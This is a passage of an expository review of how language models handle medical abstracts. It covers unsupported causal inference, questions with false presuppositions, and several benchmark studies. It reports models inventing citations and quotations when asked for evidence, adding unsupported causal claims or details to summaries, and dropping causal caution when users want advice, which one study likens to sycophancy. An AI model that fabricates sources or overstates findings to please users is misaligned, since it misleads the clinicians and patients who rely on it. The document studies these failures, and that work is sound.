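# Reliability of language-model reasoning about medical literature: unsupported inference and false presupposition

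## What an abstract supports and what a question assumes

Researchers, clinicians and patients now use large language models to summarise medical papers and answer questions about them. The models often receive only a paper's abstract. One error they can make is an unsupported inference, which presents a conclusion as following from a source that neither states nor implies it. For example, a model might say that a food causes a disease when the abstract reports only an association. Another error is to accept a false presupposition, an untrue assumption that a question takes for granted. A direct answer to such a question misleads the person who asked, even if its details are accurate.

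### What an abstract contains

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' *Preparing a Manuscript for Submission to a Medical Journal* requires structured abstracts, which have labelled sections, for original research. The US National Library of Medicine's *Structured Abstracts* traces these formats to the late 1980s and early 1990s, when designers created them to help health professionals select relevant and methodologically valid articles. The library sorts the labels into five categories: background, objective, methods, results and conclusions. For anyone checking a summary, the distinction between results and conclusions matters most, because the conclusions interpret the numbers in the results and can claim more than those numbers support.

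The ICMJE asks authors to give specific effect sizes, note important limitations and avoid overinterpreting their findings. It also asks that the abstract match the article, because many readers read only the abstract, and acknowledges that the two often differ. For abstracts of randomised trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists, among other items, who was eligible, how participants were allocated to groups, the main result with its size and precision, and important harms. Even an abstract that includes every listed item leaves out most of the paper. A claim that goes beyond the abstract may therefore have support in the full text, so it makes little sense to call a claim "supported" without naming the supporting text.

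### An invented example and its figures

No such study exists as the one below. It is an invention for illustration.

> *Background:* Earlier studies disagree about coffee and type 2 diabetes. *Objective:* We aimed to compare the rate of new type 2 diabetes in coffee drinkers and non-drinkers. *Methods:* For twelve years, we followed a cohort of 4,200 adults aged 45 to 69 in one city, all free of diabetes at the start. We adjusted for age, sex, smoking and body mass index. *Results:* Type 2 diabetes developed in 640 participants. Coffee drinkers had a lower rate than non-drinkers (hazard ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.96). *Conclusions:* In this cohort, coffee drinkers developed less type 2 diabetes than non-drinkers.

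A hazard is the rate at which people who are still free of a disease develop it at a given moment. The hazard ratio divides the rate among coffee drinkers by the rate among non-drinkers, so 1 would mean no difference and 0.82 means the drinkers' rate is 18% lower. The 18% is relative to the non-drinkers' rate. If 17 of every 100 non-drinkers developed diabetes over the twelve years, a ratio of 0.82 would correspond to about 14 of every 100 drinkers, or about three fewer per 100.

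The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty due to chance. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true ratio, provided their statistical model held. Here the interval runs from a 30% lower rate to a 4% lower one, so it excludes a ratio of 1. Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues (2007), in *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, point out that the real range of uncertainty is larger, because the interval does not account for problems in a study's design or measurements.

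### Why the association does not establish a cause

The coffee study is observational because the investigators recorded who drank coffee and did nothing to change it. It is a cohort study, in which investigators record people's exposures and then wait to see who falls ill. In a case-control study, they start with people who already have the disease and compare their past exposures with those of people who do not. In a cross-sectional study, they measure exposure and disease at a single point in time. Vandenbroucke and colleagues estimate that about nine in ten research papers in clinical specialty journals report observational studies like these.

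In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the treatment, so any other differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones, are also due to chance. Matching cannot achieve this in an observational study. *Checklists to improve the quality of the orthopaedic literature* notes that groups matched on known factors may still differ on unknown ones. Hopewell and colleagues accordingly regard well-designed and properly executed randomised trials as the most reliable evidence on the benefits of healthcare interventions.

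Without randomisation, something other than the exposure can produce a difference between the groups. Confounding occurs when another factor affects the outcome and is also associated with the exposure. Vandenbroucke and colleagues give the example of doctors who prescribe oral contraceptives less often to women with raised blood pressure. A simple comparison would then find less heart disease among women on the pill and might suggest that the pill protects the heart. The difference is real, but the causal interpretation is wrong. Investigators can adjust for the confounders they have measured, as the coffee study does for smoking, but some confounding usually remains, for example from income, which the invented study did not record, or from exercise.

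Reverse causation means that the disease, or its early stages, changes the exposure. The risk is clearest in cross-sectional studies, where it can be hard to establish which came first. Starting with people who don't have diabetes reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because blood sugar can rise for years before a diagnosis. Someone whose doctor has warned them about rising blood sugar may give up sweetened coffee and become a non-drinker shortly before being diagnosed.

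Selection distorts a comparison when the chance of being in the study, or of staying in it, depends on both exposure and outcome. Some case-control studies found an association between having a young mother and childhood leukaemia. Vandenbroucke and colleagues report that this association arose because young women with healthy children were less likely to take part than young women with sick ones, which left too few young mothers in the comparison group. In the coffee cohort, drinkers who became ill might have dropped out more often than other participants, which would make the count of diabetes among drinkers too low.

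The gap between association and cause also has a compact mathematical form. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, take it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let T be 1 for people who get a treatment and 0 for those who do not, and let Y be the outcome. The causal effect is

E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

where E stands for the average and "do" means that someone sets T from outside, for everybody, whatever would otherwise have determined it. An observational study gives averages of the form E[Y | T = 1], the outcome among people who happened to have T = 1. Randomisation brings the two together, because a coin toss sets T. In the coffee study the participants' own lives set it.

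Observational research can still help answer causal questions. Vandenbroucke and colleagues find a small increase in childhood leukaemia after X-rays in the womb credible, because no other explanation is obvious and radiation is well established as a carcinogen. They are much more sceptical that eating two to four eggs a week doubles the risk of ovarian cancer, because diet is associated with many other habits and with social position. Both judgements draw on evidence from outside the study, and a single observational abstract on its own leaves the causal question open.

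### Supported, contradicted, not settled

Researchers who study inference from text use three labels for the relation between a text and a claim. The definitions below follow Jullien and colleagues, who apply them to clinical trial reports.

| Label | Technical term | Condition | Example from the coffee abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Entailment | If the text is true, the claim must be true | Coffee drinkers in the cohort developed diabetes at a lower rate than non-drinkers |
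| Contradicted | Contradiction | If the text is true, the claim must be false | Coffee drinkers in the cohort developed diabetes at a higher rate than non-drinkers |
| Not settled by the text | Neutrality | The text could be true whether the claim is true or false | Drinking coffee prevents diabetes |

People easily confuse "not settled" with "false". Coffee may well prevent diabetes, and the abstract would read the same if it did. Even specialists make this mistake. In one of their templates, Jullien and colleagues pair the claim that a drug works with a measurement taken after its first dose, without a comparison group. They label the pair a contradiction, but by their own definitions "neutral" fits better, because a measurement without a comparison group does not rule out that the drug works.

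Entailment also separates the text from prior knowledge, which is what a model learned in training. Some of that knowledge is necessary, since reading "hazard ratio 0.82" as a lower rate requires knowing what a hazard ratio is. Problems arise when a model uses prior knowledge to add findings as well as to interpret words. If it adds that decaffeinated coffee shows the same pattern, the abstract does not entail that statement, even if it is true and other studies have reported it. A reader who asked what this study found would be misinformed about its results.

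### What a question takes for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) describes presupposition as information that speakers mark as taken for granted, outside the main point of what they assert. The usual way to detect it is the negation test. "The patient has stopped smoking" and its negation, "The patient has not stopped smoking", both imply that the patient used to smoke, so the past smoking is a presupposition. Only the first sentence implies that the patient does not smoke now, which makes that an ordinary entailment. Some inferences survive negation but disappear when the sentence becomes a question or follows "if", so the entry recommends trying several such settings.

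The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* gives Belnap and Steel's definition, under which a question presupposes a statement if the question can have no true answer unless that statement is true. Take "Why does coffee prevent diabetes?" One possible answer is "Coffee prevents diabetes because it reduces inflammation." Negating the reason gives "It is not because it reduces inflammation that coffee prevents diabetes", which still implies that coffee prevents diabetes. Any direct answer accepts that claim. Rejecting it requires a corrective answer, one that denies the presupposition, which most theorists do not count as a direct answer.

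Strictly speaking, "Doesn't coffee prevent diabetes?" does not presuppose that coffee prevents diabetes, because "no" is as direct an answer as "yes". But this wording normally conveys that the person asking expects a yes, and a model that replies "yes" has accepted the claim as fully as one that explains it. A flat "no" would also go too far, because the abstract does not show that coffee fails to prevent diabetes.

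Veazie (2018), in *Understanding Scientific Inquiry*, analyses a question of the same form, "How does stress cause depression?" If stress does not cause depression, Veazie calls the question illegitimate, because nothing could answer it. If nobody knows whether it does, the question is premature, and "Does stress cause depression?" has to come first. For Veazie, both judgments depend on what a given person believes, so a question can be legitimate for one scientist and premature for another. Judged against the coffee abstract instead of a person's beliefs, "How does coffee prevent diabetes?" is premature, because the abstract does not settle whether coffee prevents diabetes. If the text instead reported a large trial that had ruled out any protective effect, the same question would be illegitimate. In both cases, a careful answer addresses the assumption before discussing mechanisms.

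Such questions can be sincere. In *MedRedFlag*, Sambara, Mishra and colleagues (2026) give the example of a frightened patient who has found a small bump under one arm and asks for the best treatments for lymphoma. Listing treatments would answer the question directly but accept a diagnosis that nobody has made.

### One faithful answer and four faulty ones

If someone gives a model the coffee abstract and asks what the study found, a faithful answer might be: "Over twelve years, coffee drinkers in a cohort of 4,200 adults aged 45 to 69 developed type 2 diabetes at about an 18% lower rate than non-drinkers did (hazard ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.96). The study was observational, so it does not show that coffee caused the difference."

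"Drinking coffee lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes" overstates the abstract's finding, though it sounds like a short paraphrase. "Lowers" means that coffee causes the reduction, but the abstract only reports a comparison between people who drink coffee and people who don't.

"Adults who drink coffee are less likely to develop diabetes" avoids the causal verb but overgeneralises, because it covers adults everywhere and the participants were middle-aged or older and lived in one city. It is also a generic, a general statement with no quantity attached, so a reader cannot tell how many adults it covers or how large the difference is. Vandenbroucke and colleagues treat the reach of a result as a matter of judgement, which depends among other things on the age, sex, ethnicity and other illnesses of the people to whom someone wants to apply it. The answer leaves out this judgement, and the abstract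 gives little information for making it.

A third faulty answer reads: "Coffee drinkers had a lower rate of diabetes, and the rate was lowest among those who drank three to four cups a day." The first half is correct, but the abstract doesn't mention the number of cups, so the second half must have come from the model's prior knowledge or been made up. This kind of error is hard to spot without checking the abstract, because the added detail is specific and plausible.

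In the last case, the question changes to "How does coffee prevent diabetes?" and the model replies, "Compounds in coffee slow the absorption of glucose and make cells more responsive to insulin." The question assumes that coffee prevents diabetes, and the model accepts that assumption without stating it. The model also supplies the mechanism from memory, which is a second error. A better reply would be, "This study found a lower rate of diabetes among coffee drinkers, but it does not show that coffee prevents diabetes. The abstract does not mention a mechanism."

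### Where unsupported content enters

Unsupported content can enter an answer from the source's wording, the model, or the question. This division serves only to organise the text, and published classifications categorise such content differently.

The invented abstract behind the faulty answers above drew only conclusions that its results supported. Real abstracts sometimes go further. *Becoming sceptical*, a recollection in the James Lind Library, describes the abstracts of the 1980s as about 150 words long, with few details of methods and often with conclusions that went beyond the evidence in the report. Hopewell and colleagues still describe spin, which is reporting that makes results look more favourable than the data support, as frequent in the abstracts of trials. If the coffee abstract had ended "Coffee protects against type 2 diabetes", a model could have repeated that sentence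 and passed a check against the abstract. Only a check against the study's design and results would have revealed the error.

When the source is sound and the question is neutral, as in the first three faulty answers, the model adds the unsupported claim by strengthening a verb, widening a population or filling in a detail from its training. With "How does coffee prevent diabetes?", the person asking supplies the unsupported claim and the model fails to challenge it. These errors can combine. A patient who has read a spun conclusion may ask a question that assumes it, and the model may then add a mechanism from its training.

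## Reading a cause into a reported association

The first faulty answer about the coffee study, "Drinking coffee lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes", is a causal overstatement because the abstract reports only an association. To avoid this error, a model has to identify which passages state a cause, and the wording of medical abstracts often makes this hard.

A causal claim is easy to recognize when the passage contains an explicit marker such as "because", "due to" or "leads to". Many words are ambiguous. "Lower" describes a difference in "coffee drinkers had lower rates" and an effect in "coffee lowered the rate". A hedge, as in "coffee may lower the rate", leaves it unclear whether the authors are making a causal claim at all. Sometimes the text states no causal link and the reader supplies one. "The patient has an infection. His temperature rose" states two facts, and almost everyone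 will infer that the infection caused the rise.

The researchers discussed below compared or scored a model's answers against human judgements, without looking inside the model to see how it weighs these cues. It therefore matters how well people agree with one another.

### How people read the same wording

For *Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research*, Haber, Wieten and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,170 articles published between 2010 and 2019, 65 from each of 18 prominent medical, public health and epidemiology journals. None of the articles reported a randomised trial. In each abstract, reviewers found the sentence that linked the main exposure to the main outcome and rated how strongly it implied a cause. They rated it "none" if it did not imply at all that the authors had identified a causal relationship, "weak" if it might imply this, "moderate" if it mostly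 did, and "strong" if it clearly did. Two reviewers rated each article independently, and a third saw both reviews and decided the final rating.

The final ratings of causal implication were none for 13.8% of abstracts, weak for 34.2%, moderate for 33.2% and strong for 18.7%. About half of the abstracts mostly or clearly implied a cause, although "cause" was the main linking word in only nine of them. By far the most common linking word was "associate", in 535 abstracts (45.7%). It was also the most common in a comparison set of 105 randomised trials, so the word is a poor guide to a study's design. The reviewers did not judge whether the evidence justified the wording, so a "strong" rating does not by itself show that an abstract overstated its evidence.

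The reviewers also rated linking words in isolation, and 26 of 47 thought that "associate" carried at least some causal implication. They came close to consensus only on "cause". The two independent reviewers of each whole sentence chose the same point on the scale only 35.1% of the time, and in almost a quarter of cases they were two or three points apart. The reviewers had training in epidemiology, statistics and related fields, had received an hour of instruction, and could discuss the guidelines as they worked. Haber and colleagues regard the disagreement as a result in its own right. The disagreement also means that a test with one correct label per sentence will sometimes mark a model wrong for a reading that many experts share.

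Recommendations also encourage a causal reading. Of the 400 abstracts that made a recommendation, 44.5% made one that implied a cause more strongly than the linking sentence did. For example, an abstract might report that coffee drinking "was associated with" less diabetes and then advise adults at risk to drink coffee. The advice makes sense only if coffee helps prevent diabetes, so anyone connecting the two sentences has to assume that it does.

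In *Who is more likely to make causal claims in observational studies?*, Wang and Yu (2026) applied a simpler scale to far more text. They classified sentences from the conclusions of abstracts as causal, correlational or neither. A causal sentence uses a term of direct causation, such as "increase", "lead to" or "contribute to", or puts "can" before a causal verb. A correlational sentence uses a phrase such as "associated with", or softens a causal claim with a word such as "may" or "probably". Wang and Yu grouped softened claims with associations because, according to earlier research, general readers struggle to tell the two apart.

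They labelled 3,061 sentences by this scheme, trained a small language model on them, and ran it on observational studies indexed in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. Of 91,933 abstracts whose conclusions made a causal or correlational claim, 31.7% made at least one causal claim. This count excludes almost 27,000 abstracts that made neither kind of claim, and including them lowers the share to about a quarter.

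That is well below the half that Haber and colleagues found, but the two teams counted different things. A reviewer can read "may reduce" as a fairly strong suggestion of causation, whereas Wang and Yu classify it as correlation. *PubMedCausal* (Kunle-John, Paul and colleagues, 2026) provides a third set of rules, used to label passages from abstracts for testing models. The table applies the two sets of written rules to invented sentences about coffee.

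| Sentence | Wang and Yu | Kunle-John and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee lowered the rate of diabetes | Causal | Causal |
| Coffee can lower the rate of diabetes | Causal | Causal |
| Coffee may lower the rate of diabetes | Correlational | Not causal |
| Coffee drinking was associated with a lower rate of diabetes | Correlational | Not causal |

Under both sets of rules, the choice between "can" and "may" determines a statement's label. Neither set accounts for study design, so "coffee lowered the rate" counts as a causal statement whether it follows a randomised trial or a survey.

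Who wrote the abstract also matters. After adjusting for journal, year, topic and study design, Wang and Yu found causal claims more often in the work of less experienced authors and smaller teams. A causal verb in a conclusion is therefore an uncertain sign of stronger evidence. (This is itself an observational finding. Their abstract concludes that the results "suggest" causal language is partly "driven" by authors' backgrounds, a sentence that their own scheme would probably count as correlational.)

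### When inferring a cause is reasonable

Trained reviewers who see a cause in "associated with" may have a good reason. Lassiter and Franke (2024) argue in *The rationality of inferring causation from correlational language* that the inference can be a sensible response to the way people communicate. One of their examples is a sign on lift doors at the University of Edinburgh that urges people to take the stairs and adds that active adults have greater cognitive function. The claim about cognitive function would also be literally true if people with sharper minds simply exercised more, but then it would give nobody a reason to take the stairs. Readers who assume the writer meant to be relevant will therefore conclude that exercise improves cognition. Linguists call this an implicature, something a speaker conveys without stating and can withdraw without self-contradiction.

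To see what drives such inferences, Lassiter and Franke gave people statements about things with nonsense names and made them choose which one caused the other, with no option to say that neither did. Of 94 people who read "A is associated with B", 68% chose B as the cause. Of 109 who read "A and B are associated", only 30% did. The two sentences report the same fact, so the participants must have been responding to the grammar. When the sentence identified one item as a drug, almost 90% chose the drug as the cause, wherever it stood in the sentence. Lassiter and Franke explain this by the questions that people expect a speaker to be answering, because a drug's effects are usually of more interest than its causes. They also tried to change the topic of the sentence with the words "Speaking of A", but this did not have the effect they predicted.

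A second pair of experiments, with about 200 people each, left room for that doubt. Participants decided whether a group of space colonists should grow a plant called ralocrop alongside a crop they needed to survive. Some read that a high yield of the crop "is associated with" the presence of ralocrop. Others read that the yield was high whenever the colonists also grew ralocrop, and others read about the association but were told there was no evidence of causation. When the story mentioned a possible drawback of growing both plants, people who read only about the association chose to grow both more often than people who also read the denial. The experiments detected no clear difference between people who read only about the association and people who read that the yield was high whenever the colonists grew both. But every version mentioned ralocrop, and Lassiter and Franke concede that the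 mention alone may have made people more inclined to grow it.

The argument works best for someone who has to act on advice. Scientists briefing the colonists would have little reason to mention a plant that made no difference. The argument is a weaker excuse for a model when someone has asked what a source says. The suggested cause is only an implicature, and the text does not entail it, because the reported association can be real even if the suggested cause is false. The argument also assumes that the writer mentioned the association to guide a decision, but the wording of an abstract may instead reflect a journal's rules. Haber and colleagues point out that some journals prohibit causal language for anything other than a randomised trial, so authors may have to write "associated with" whether they are convinced that coffee prevents diabetes or doubt it.

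A model might still infer from an abstract, perhaps correctly, that the researchers believe the association is causal. It could report this as their apparent view, but presenting it as the study's finding would be a natural but unsupported inference.

The colonist experiments also suggest that copying the source's wording is not always enough, because a model that repeats "associated with" also passes on the implication of causation. In the version with a cost, an explicit denial changed what people chose. This is some reason to prefer answers that say outright that the study does not show a causal effect, although the experiment's denial ("no evidence") was stronger than most observational abstracts would justify.

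### Telling causal passages from the rest

To build their test, Kunle-John and colleagues searched PubMed for abstracts from 2025 with the keyword "causality" and cut them into passages of two to five sentences. Two annotators labelled each passage independently, and a panel settled disputes. The annotators were to reject hedged claims, bare associations, claims merely attributed to someone else, and mentions of causation without a direction, such as a statement that researchers investigated "the causal relationship between X and Y". Of 30,000 passages, 3,945 (13%) stated a cause.

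The labels are less reliable than the rules. The two annotators agreed on 90% of passages, but most passages were not causal, so they would often have agreed by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the published examples are also questionable. In one, an examination is well tolerated and "consequently" the authors support its use. The good tolerance is labeled as a cause of the support, although it is a reason for a recommendation.

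Half of the passages served as the test set. A false positive is a passage that states no cause but is labelled causal, and a miss is a causal passage that the model fails to label as such. Precision is the share of passages labelled causal that are causal, and recall is the share of causal passages that the model finds. The table gives results for four of the models, using the best-suited instructions for each prompted model. The counts for the prompted models are calculated from their published precision and recall.

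| Model | Misses, of about 1,970 causal passages | False positives, of about 13,030 others | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT, trained on the other half | 494 (25%) | 550 (4%) | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | about 710 (36%) | about 2,930 (23%) | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, prompted | about 260 (13%) | about 5,860 (45%) | 23% |
| DeepSeek-7B, prompted | about 230 (12%) | about 9,170 (70%) | 16% |
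| Labelling every passage causal | 0 | 13,030 (100%) | 13% |

PubMedBERT, a small text classifier, made the two errors about equally often. The prompted models, which are general-purpose language models, mostly erred by labelling passages causal when the annotators had not. DeepSeek-7B was only slightly more precise than a rule that labels everything causal. Part of the gap comes from familiarity with the labelling rules, because PubMedBERT was trained on 15,000 passages labelled under the same rules, while the prompted models had only a description of them and at most a few examples.

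The instructions could also greatly change a model's behaviour. Given a few examples, Llama 3.3 70B found 79% of the causal passages at a precision of 16%. When the prompt combined a worked example with a request to reason step by step, the model labelled about six of 15,000 passages causal, only one of them correctly. This drop probably has more to do with the format of the answers than with how the model read the passages. Each figure for Llama therefore applies only to the prompt used.

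PubMedBERT found 84% of the causal passages that contained at least one explicitly marked cause, but only 50% of those in which every cause was implicit.

This test provides little evidence about how models read numerical results, because Kunle-John and colleagues removed every passage that contained a number to make the annotators' work easier. That would have excluded the main finding of the coffee abstract, with its hazard ratio of 0.82. Searching for "causality" will also have favoured papers that discuss causation over papers that only report a finding.

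*Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether causal words mislead models. It gave 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters passages from 12 datasets, some medical and others from news, finance and general knowledge. In some datasets, the causal passages had explicit markers, but the non-causal passages also had causal words, as in "The cause of the rash is unknown", so a model could not succeed by spotting the word "cause". Other datasets had no markers.

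Causal passages were much more common here than in PubMedCausal. They made up 382 of 729 single-sentence items with markers and 99 of 321 without. Among multi-sentence items, they made up 90 of 125 with markers and 21 of 43 without.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had the highest average score for detecting causal passages. With a plain instruction and no examples, it missed or failed to answer only 50 of the 592 causal items. But it wrongly accepted as causal 255 of the non-causal items that contained causal words, or two in three, and 80 of those that didn't, or one in three. The two groups contained different passages, so the causal words may not explain the whole difference. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, given three examples, was more likely to make the opposite error, missing 54% of the causal single sentences and wrongly accepting 29% of the non-causal ones with causal words.

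These counts come from the precision and recall in the paper's appendix. Anuyah and colleagues emphasise an average detection score of 49.57% for the DeepSeek model, which does not match that model's accuracies in the same appendix, which range from 50% to 84%. Accuracy also needs to be compared with a baseline. On the single sentences with markers, answering "causal" every time would be right 52% of the time, and the DeepSeek model's best result was 65%.

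The passage about the patient with an infection and a rising temperature is this paper's example of a causal passage without a marker. The annotators were supposed to accept only links that the text states as fact, but this text states none. Readers infer the link from what they know about infections. A model is therefore scored as correct when it adds a cause from prior knowledge, and the same step produces an overstatement when the two facts are coffee drinking and less diabetes. High scores on implicit causes do not necessarily show that a model reports only what the text states.

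Neither team tested a leading proprietary model, and several of the open models were small even for their time. So the results are a better guide to which errors to look for than to how often current models make them.

### When the user wants advice

In the June 2026 working paper *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura tested four stronger models (GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Okumura defines causal caution as withholding a causal judgement that the evidence does not justify, and explaining why. To show it, an answer must acknowledge that the evidence is insufficient to establish a cause, identify specific obstacles such as confounding or reverse causation, and propose further checks, such as an experiment.

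The test used six business scenarios written in Japanese, each describing a correlation between a company's use of generative AI and some outcome. In one, firms that had adopted AI agents held fewer meetings, but they might have adopted the agents because they already wanted fewer meetings. Okumura presented the same facts in two versions. In the academic version, Okumura told the model to examine the data "academically and logically from the perspective of causal relationships". In the practical version, Okumura asked for advice on a management decision, in a form that the user could present at a meeting. Each model answered both versions of each scenario ten times, which gave 60 answers per model for each version and 480 in all.

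Claude Opus 4.7 scored the answers from 0 to 3. An answer scored 0 if it treated the correlation as causal, 1 if it added only a vague reservation, such as "please consider carefully", 2 if it named a specific alternative explanation, and 3 if it explained what a causal conclusion would require, such as a control group. Okumura counted scores of 2 or more as cautious, so an answer could count as cautious without meeting all three criteria.

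In the academic condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro was cautious in 55 of 60 answers and the other three models in all 60. In the practical condition, each model was cautious in only 4 to 11 of 60. Of those 35 cautious answers, 34 came from one scenario, in which the user asked, "How should we judge this?" The other five scenarios already assumed a course of action, for example by asking how to explain it effectively, and there the models were cautious in 1 of 200 answers. Okumura noticed this promising pattern only after seeing the results, and it has not yet been tested, since only one scenario left the course of action open.

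In a separate run of the practical condition, Okumura followed each answer with the sentence "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships." Afterwards, 73% of Gemini's answers and 93% to 100% of the other models' answers were cautious. The models could evidently produce the objections, so a lack of knowledge about confounding does not explain why their first answers omitted them.

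Okumura suggests that a drive to be helpful suppresses caution, much as in sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of accuracy. But the models may simply have discussed causation when the prompt mentioned it, since the academic version and the follow-up sentence both mention causal relationships and the practical version does not. A neutral request, such as "What do these data show?", would have helped to separate the two explanations and been closer to what people ask about an abstract. The next section covers separate evidence on the causal wording that models add to summaries when no one has asked for advice.

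The scoring also has weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.7 was both the judge and one of the models under test. Okumura scored 50 answers without seeing the judge's scores and agreed with 90% of them, but all 50 were Claude Opus 4.7's own practical answers. Most models' answers stopped at about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which could have cut off a caveat at the end of a long plan. Okumura did not test medical questions and lists how models handle them as an open question.

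### Asking whether the literature supports a cause

Someone may also skip the abstract and ask a model whether research supports a causal claim. In *Medical Causal Hypothesis Verification with Large Language Models*, Ahmed, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked eight models about 17 such claims: GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen, Mistral, DeepSeek R1 and V3, and Gemini Pro and Flash. The claims came from an earlier analysis of repeat emergency-room visits by patients with diabetes. One was that chronic peripheral venous insufficiency (poor blood flow in the leg veins) causes a type of foot ulcer. Four clinicians had assessed the claims, and on that basis 11 counted as supported and 6 as unsupported.

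Five of the eight models reached the right conclusion on 12 of the 17 claims. That is 71%, which sounds respectable until one separates the two kinds of claim. These models accepted all 11 supported claims, so only one of their 12 correct answers can have been a rejection. They must have accepted the other five unsupported claims. Specificity, the share of false claims that a model correctly rejects, was therefore

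1 / (1 + 5) = 1/6, or about 17%.

They said yes 16 times, to 11 supported claims and 5 unsupported ones, so their precision was

11 / (11 + 5) = 11/16, or about 69%.

A program that answered yes to everything, without reading a word, would do almost as well.

| | Supported claims accepted, of 11 | Unsupported claims rejected, of 6 | Correct, of 17 | Precision | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
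| Five of the models | 11 | 1 | 12 | 11/16 (69%) | 1/6 (17%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick, the best model | 11 | 3 | 14 | 11/14 (79%) | 3/6 (50%) |
| Always answering yes | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11/17 (65%) | 0/6 (0%) |

Most of the claims were supported, so a program that labeled every claim as supported would score well on accuracy and precision. Its specificity, the share of unsupported claims it rejected, would be zero. Even the best model accepted half of the unsupported claims.

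GPT-4o was right on only 9 claims, fewer than the program that always says yes, but its published figures are inconsistent. Its recall of 0.54 means that it accepted about 6 of the supported claims. Even if it had also accepted all 6 unsupported claims, it would have cited 36 papers, three for each of the 12 accepted claims, but Ahmed and colleagues list 46.

For each yes answer, a model had to cite three papers, with a link, the exact abstract and a supporting quotation for each. The eight models gave 369 citations, of which only 103 (28%) were to real papers. Gemini Pro did best, with 28 real papers out of 48. Mistral was one of the models that reached 12 correct conclusions, but none of the 46 papers it cited exist, so a correct yes did not show that a model had evidence for it.

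The models did worse on quotations and abstracts. For the 103 real papers, the annotators found nine quotations that appeared in the paper and supported the claim, seven of them from GPT-4o, and one accurate abstract. Of the 103 papers, 67 did support the claim. The annotators marked only seven of the other 36 as reporting an association without a causal relationship. In this test, models invented sources far more often than they cited a real paper's association as evidence of a cause, although invented papers have no findings to check for this error.

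Ahmed and colleagues call the study preliminary and small-scale. Its specificity figures, for example, rest on six unsupported claims, and each of the five models correctly rejected one more of them than the program that always says yes. If those six were a random sample of unsupported claims, a 95% confidence interval for the specificity of a model that rejected one would run from below 1% to about 64%.

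The prompt also favoured a "yes" by telling the model to imagine being a medical researcher who is "trying to provide evidence for the hypothesis" and asking for the three strongest papers. Ahmed and colleagues did not try a neutral version, so their results cannot show how much of the low specificity came from the models and how much from the prompt. The prompt asked whether supporting evidence exists, whereas the clinicians had judged whether the claim was valid. A weak or mistaken paper can support a false claim, so "yes" could be a correct answer to the prompt even when the claim was false.

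It is also unclear which models could search the web. Ahmed and colleagues asked each model whether it had retrieved any documents, but a model's answer is poor evidence of whether it did. The rate of invented papers may therefore be of little use for judging a system that searches PubMed before it answers.

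## Widening and strengthening findings in summaries

In most of the tests above, a model had to judge whether a text or body of research supports a causal claim. A model summarising an abstract has to word the finding itself, and can overstate it by changing a word or two.

### From a finding to advice

Suppose the coffee study had included a cautious guess about the explanation. The first row below fairly summarizes that version, and each later row makes one more change.

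| Change | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| None | In a cohort of 4,200 adults, coffee drinkers had an 18% lower rate of diabetes than non-drinkers, and coffee may have been the reason. |
| The quantities disappear | Coffee drinkers had a lower rate of diabetes than non-drinkers, and coffee may have been the reason. |
| Past tense becomes present | Coffee drinkers have a lower rate of diabetes than non-drinkers, and coffee may be the reason. |
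| The association becomes a cause | Coffee may lower the rate of diabetes. |
| The hedge disappears | Coffee lowers the rate of diabetes. |
| The description becomes advice | People at risk of diabetes should drink coffee. |

The present tense extends the claim beyond the participants, and dropping the quantities makes it a generic. Changing the association to a cause removes the comparison the researchers made and leaves only their guess about it. Without "may", the guess reads like a result. The advice also assumes that coffee does people at risk more good than harm, which the study did not examine. Each sentence resembles the one above it, so someone who compared only neighbouring rows might accept every change.

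Real summaries can make several of these changes at once. One abstract reported that, among women who had had diabetes in pregnancy, each additional "optimal modifiable factor" was associated with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. In ChatGPT-4o's summary, every additional healthy lifestyle choice "significantly lowers the risk", which changes the past tense to the present and turns an association into a cause. This example comes from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts.

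### How often summaries broadened a conclusion

Peters and Chin-Yee looked for three kinds of broad claim, which were generics, results stated in the present tense, and recommendations. They called a text's conclusions "generalised" if the text contained at least one of these and "restricted" otherwise. They did not score whether a summary dropped a hedge or added a causal claim. So Llama 3.3's statement that a study "suggests" one drug is more effective than another at preventing blood clots counted as generalised, despite the hedge.

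The study used 100 abstracts from four leading medical journals (the *Lancet*, *NEJM*, *JAMA* and the *BMJ*) and 100 from general science journals such as *Nature* and *Science*. The models wrote 4,300 summaries of these abstracts and another 600 of full medical articles. Two experts coded the texts. A third, who did not know which texts came from models, coded 100 of them, with good agreement (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95).

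The models received one of three instructions. The first only asked for a summary, the second told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and the third told it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table shows how many texts had generalised conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts. The first four models date from the start of the project in January 2024, and Peters and Chin-Yee tested the other six in March 2025.

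| Text | Plain request | Step by step | "No inaccuracies" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| Llama 2 70B | 51 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested | not tested |
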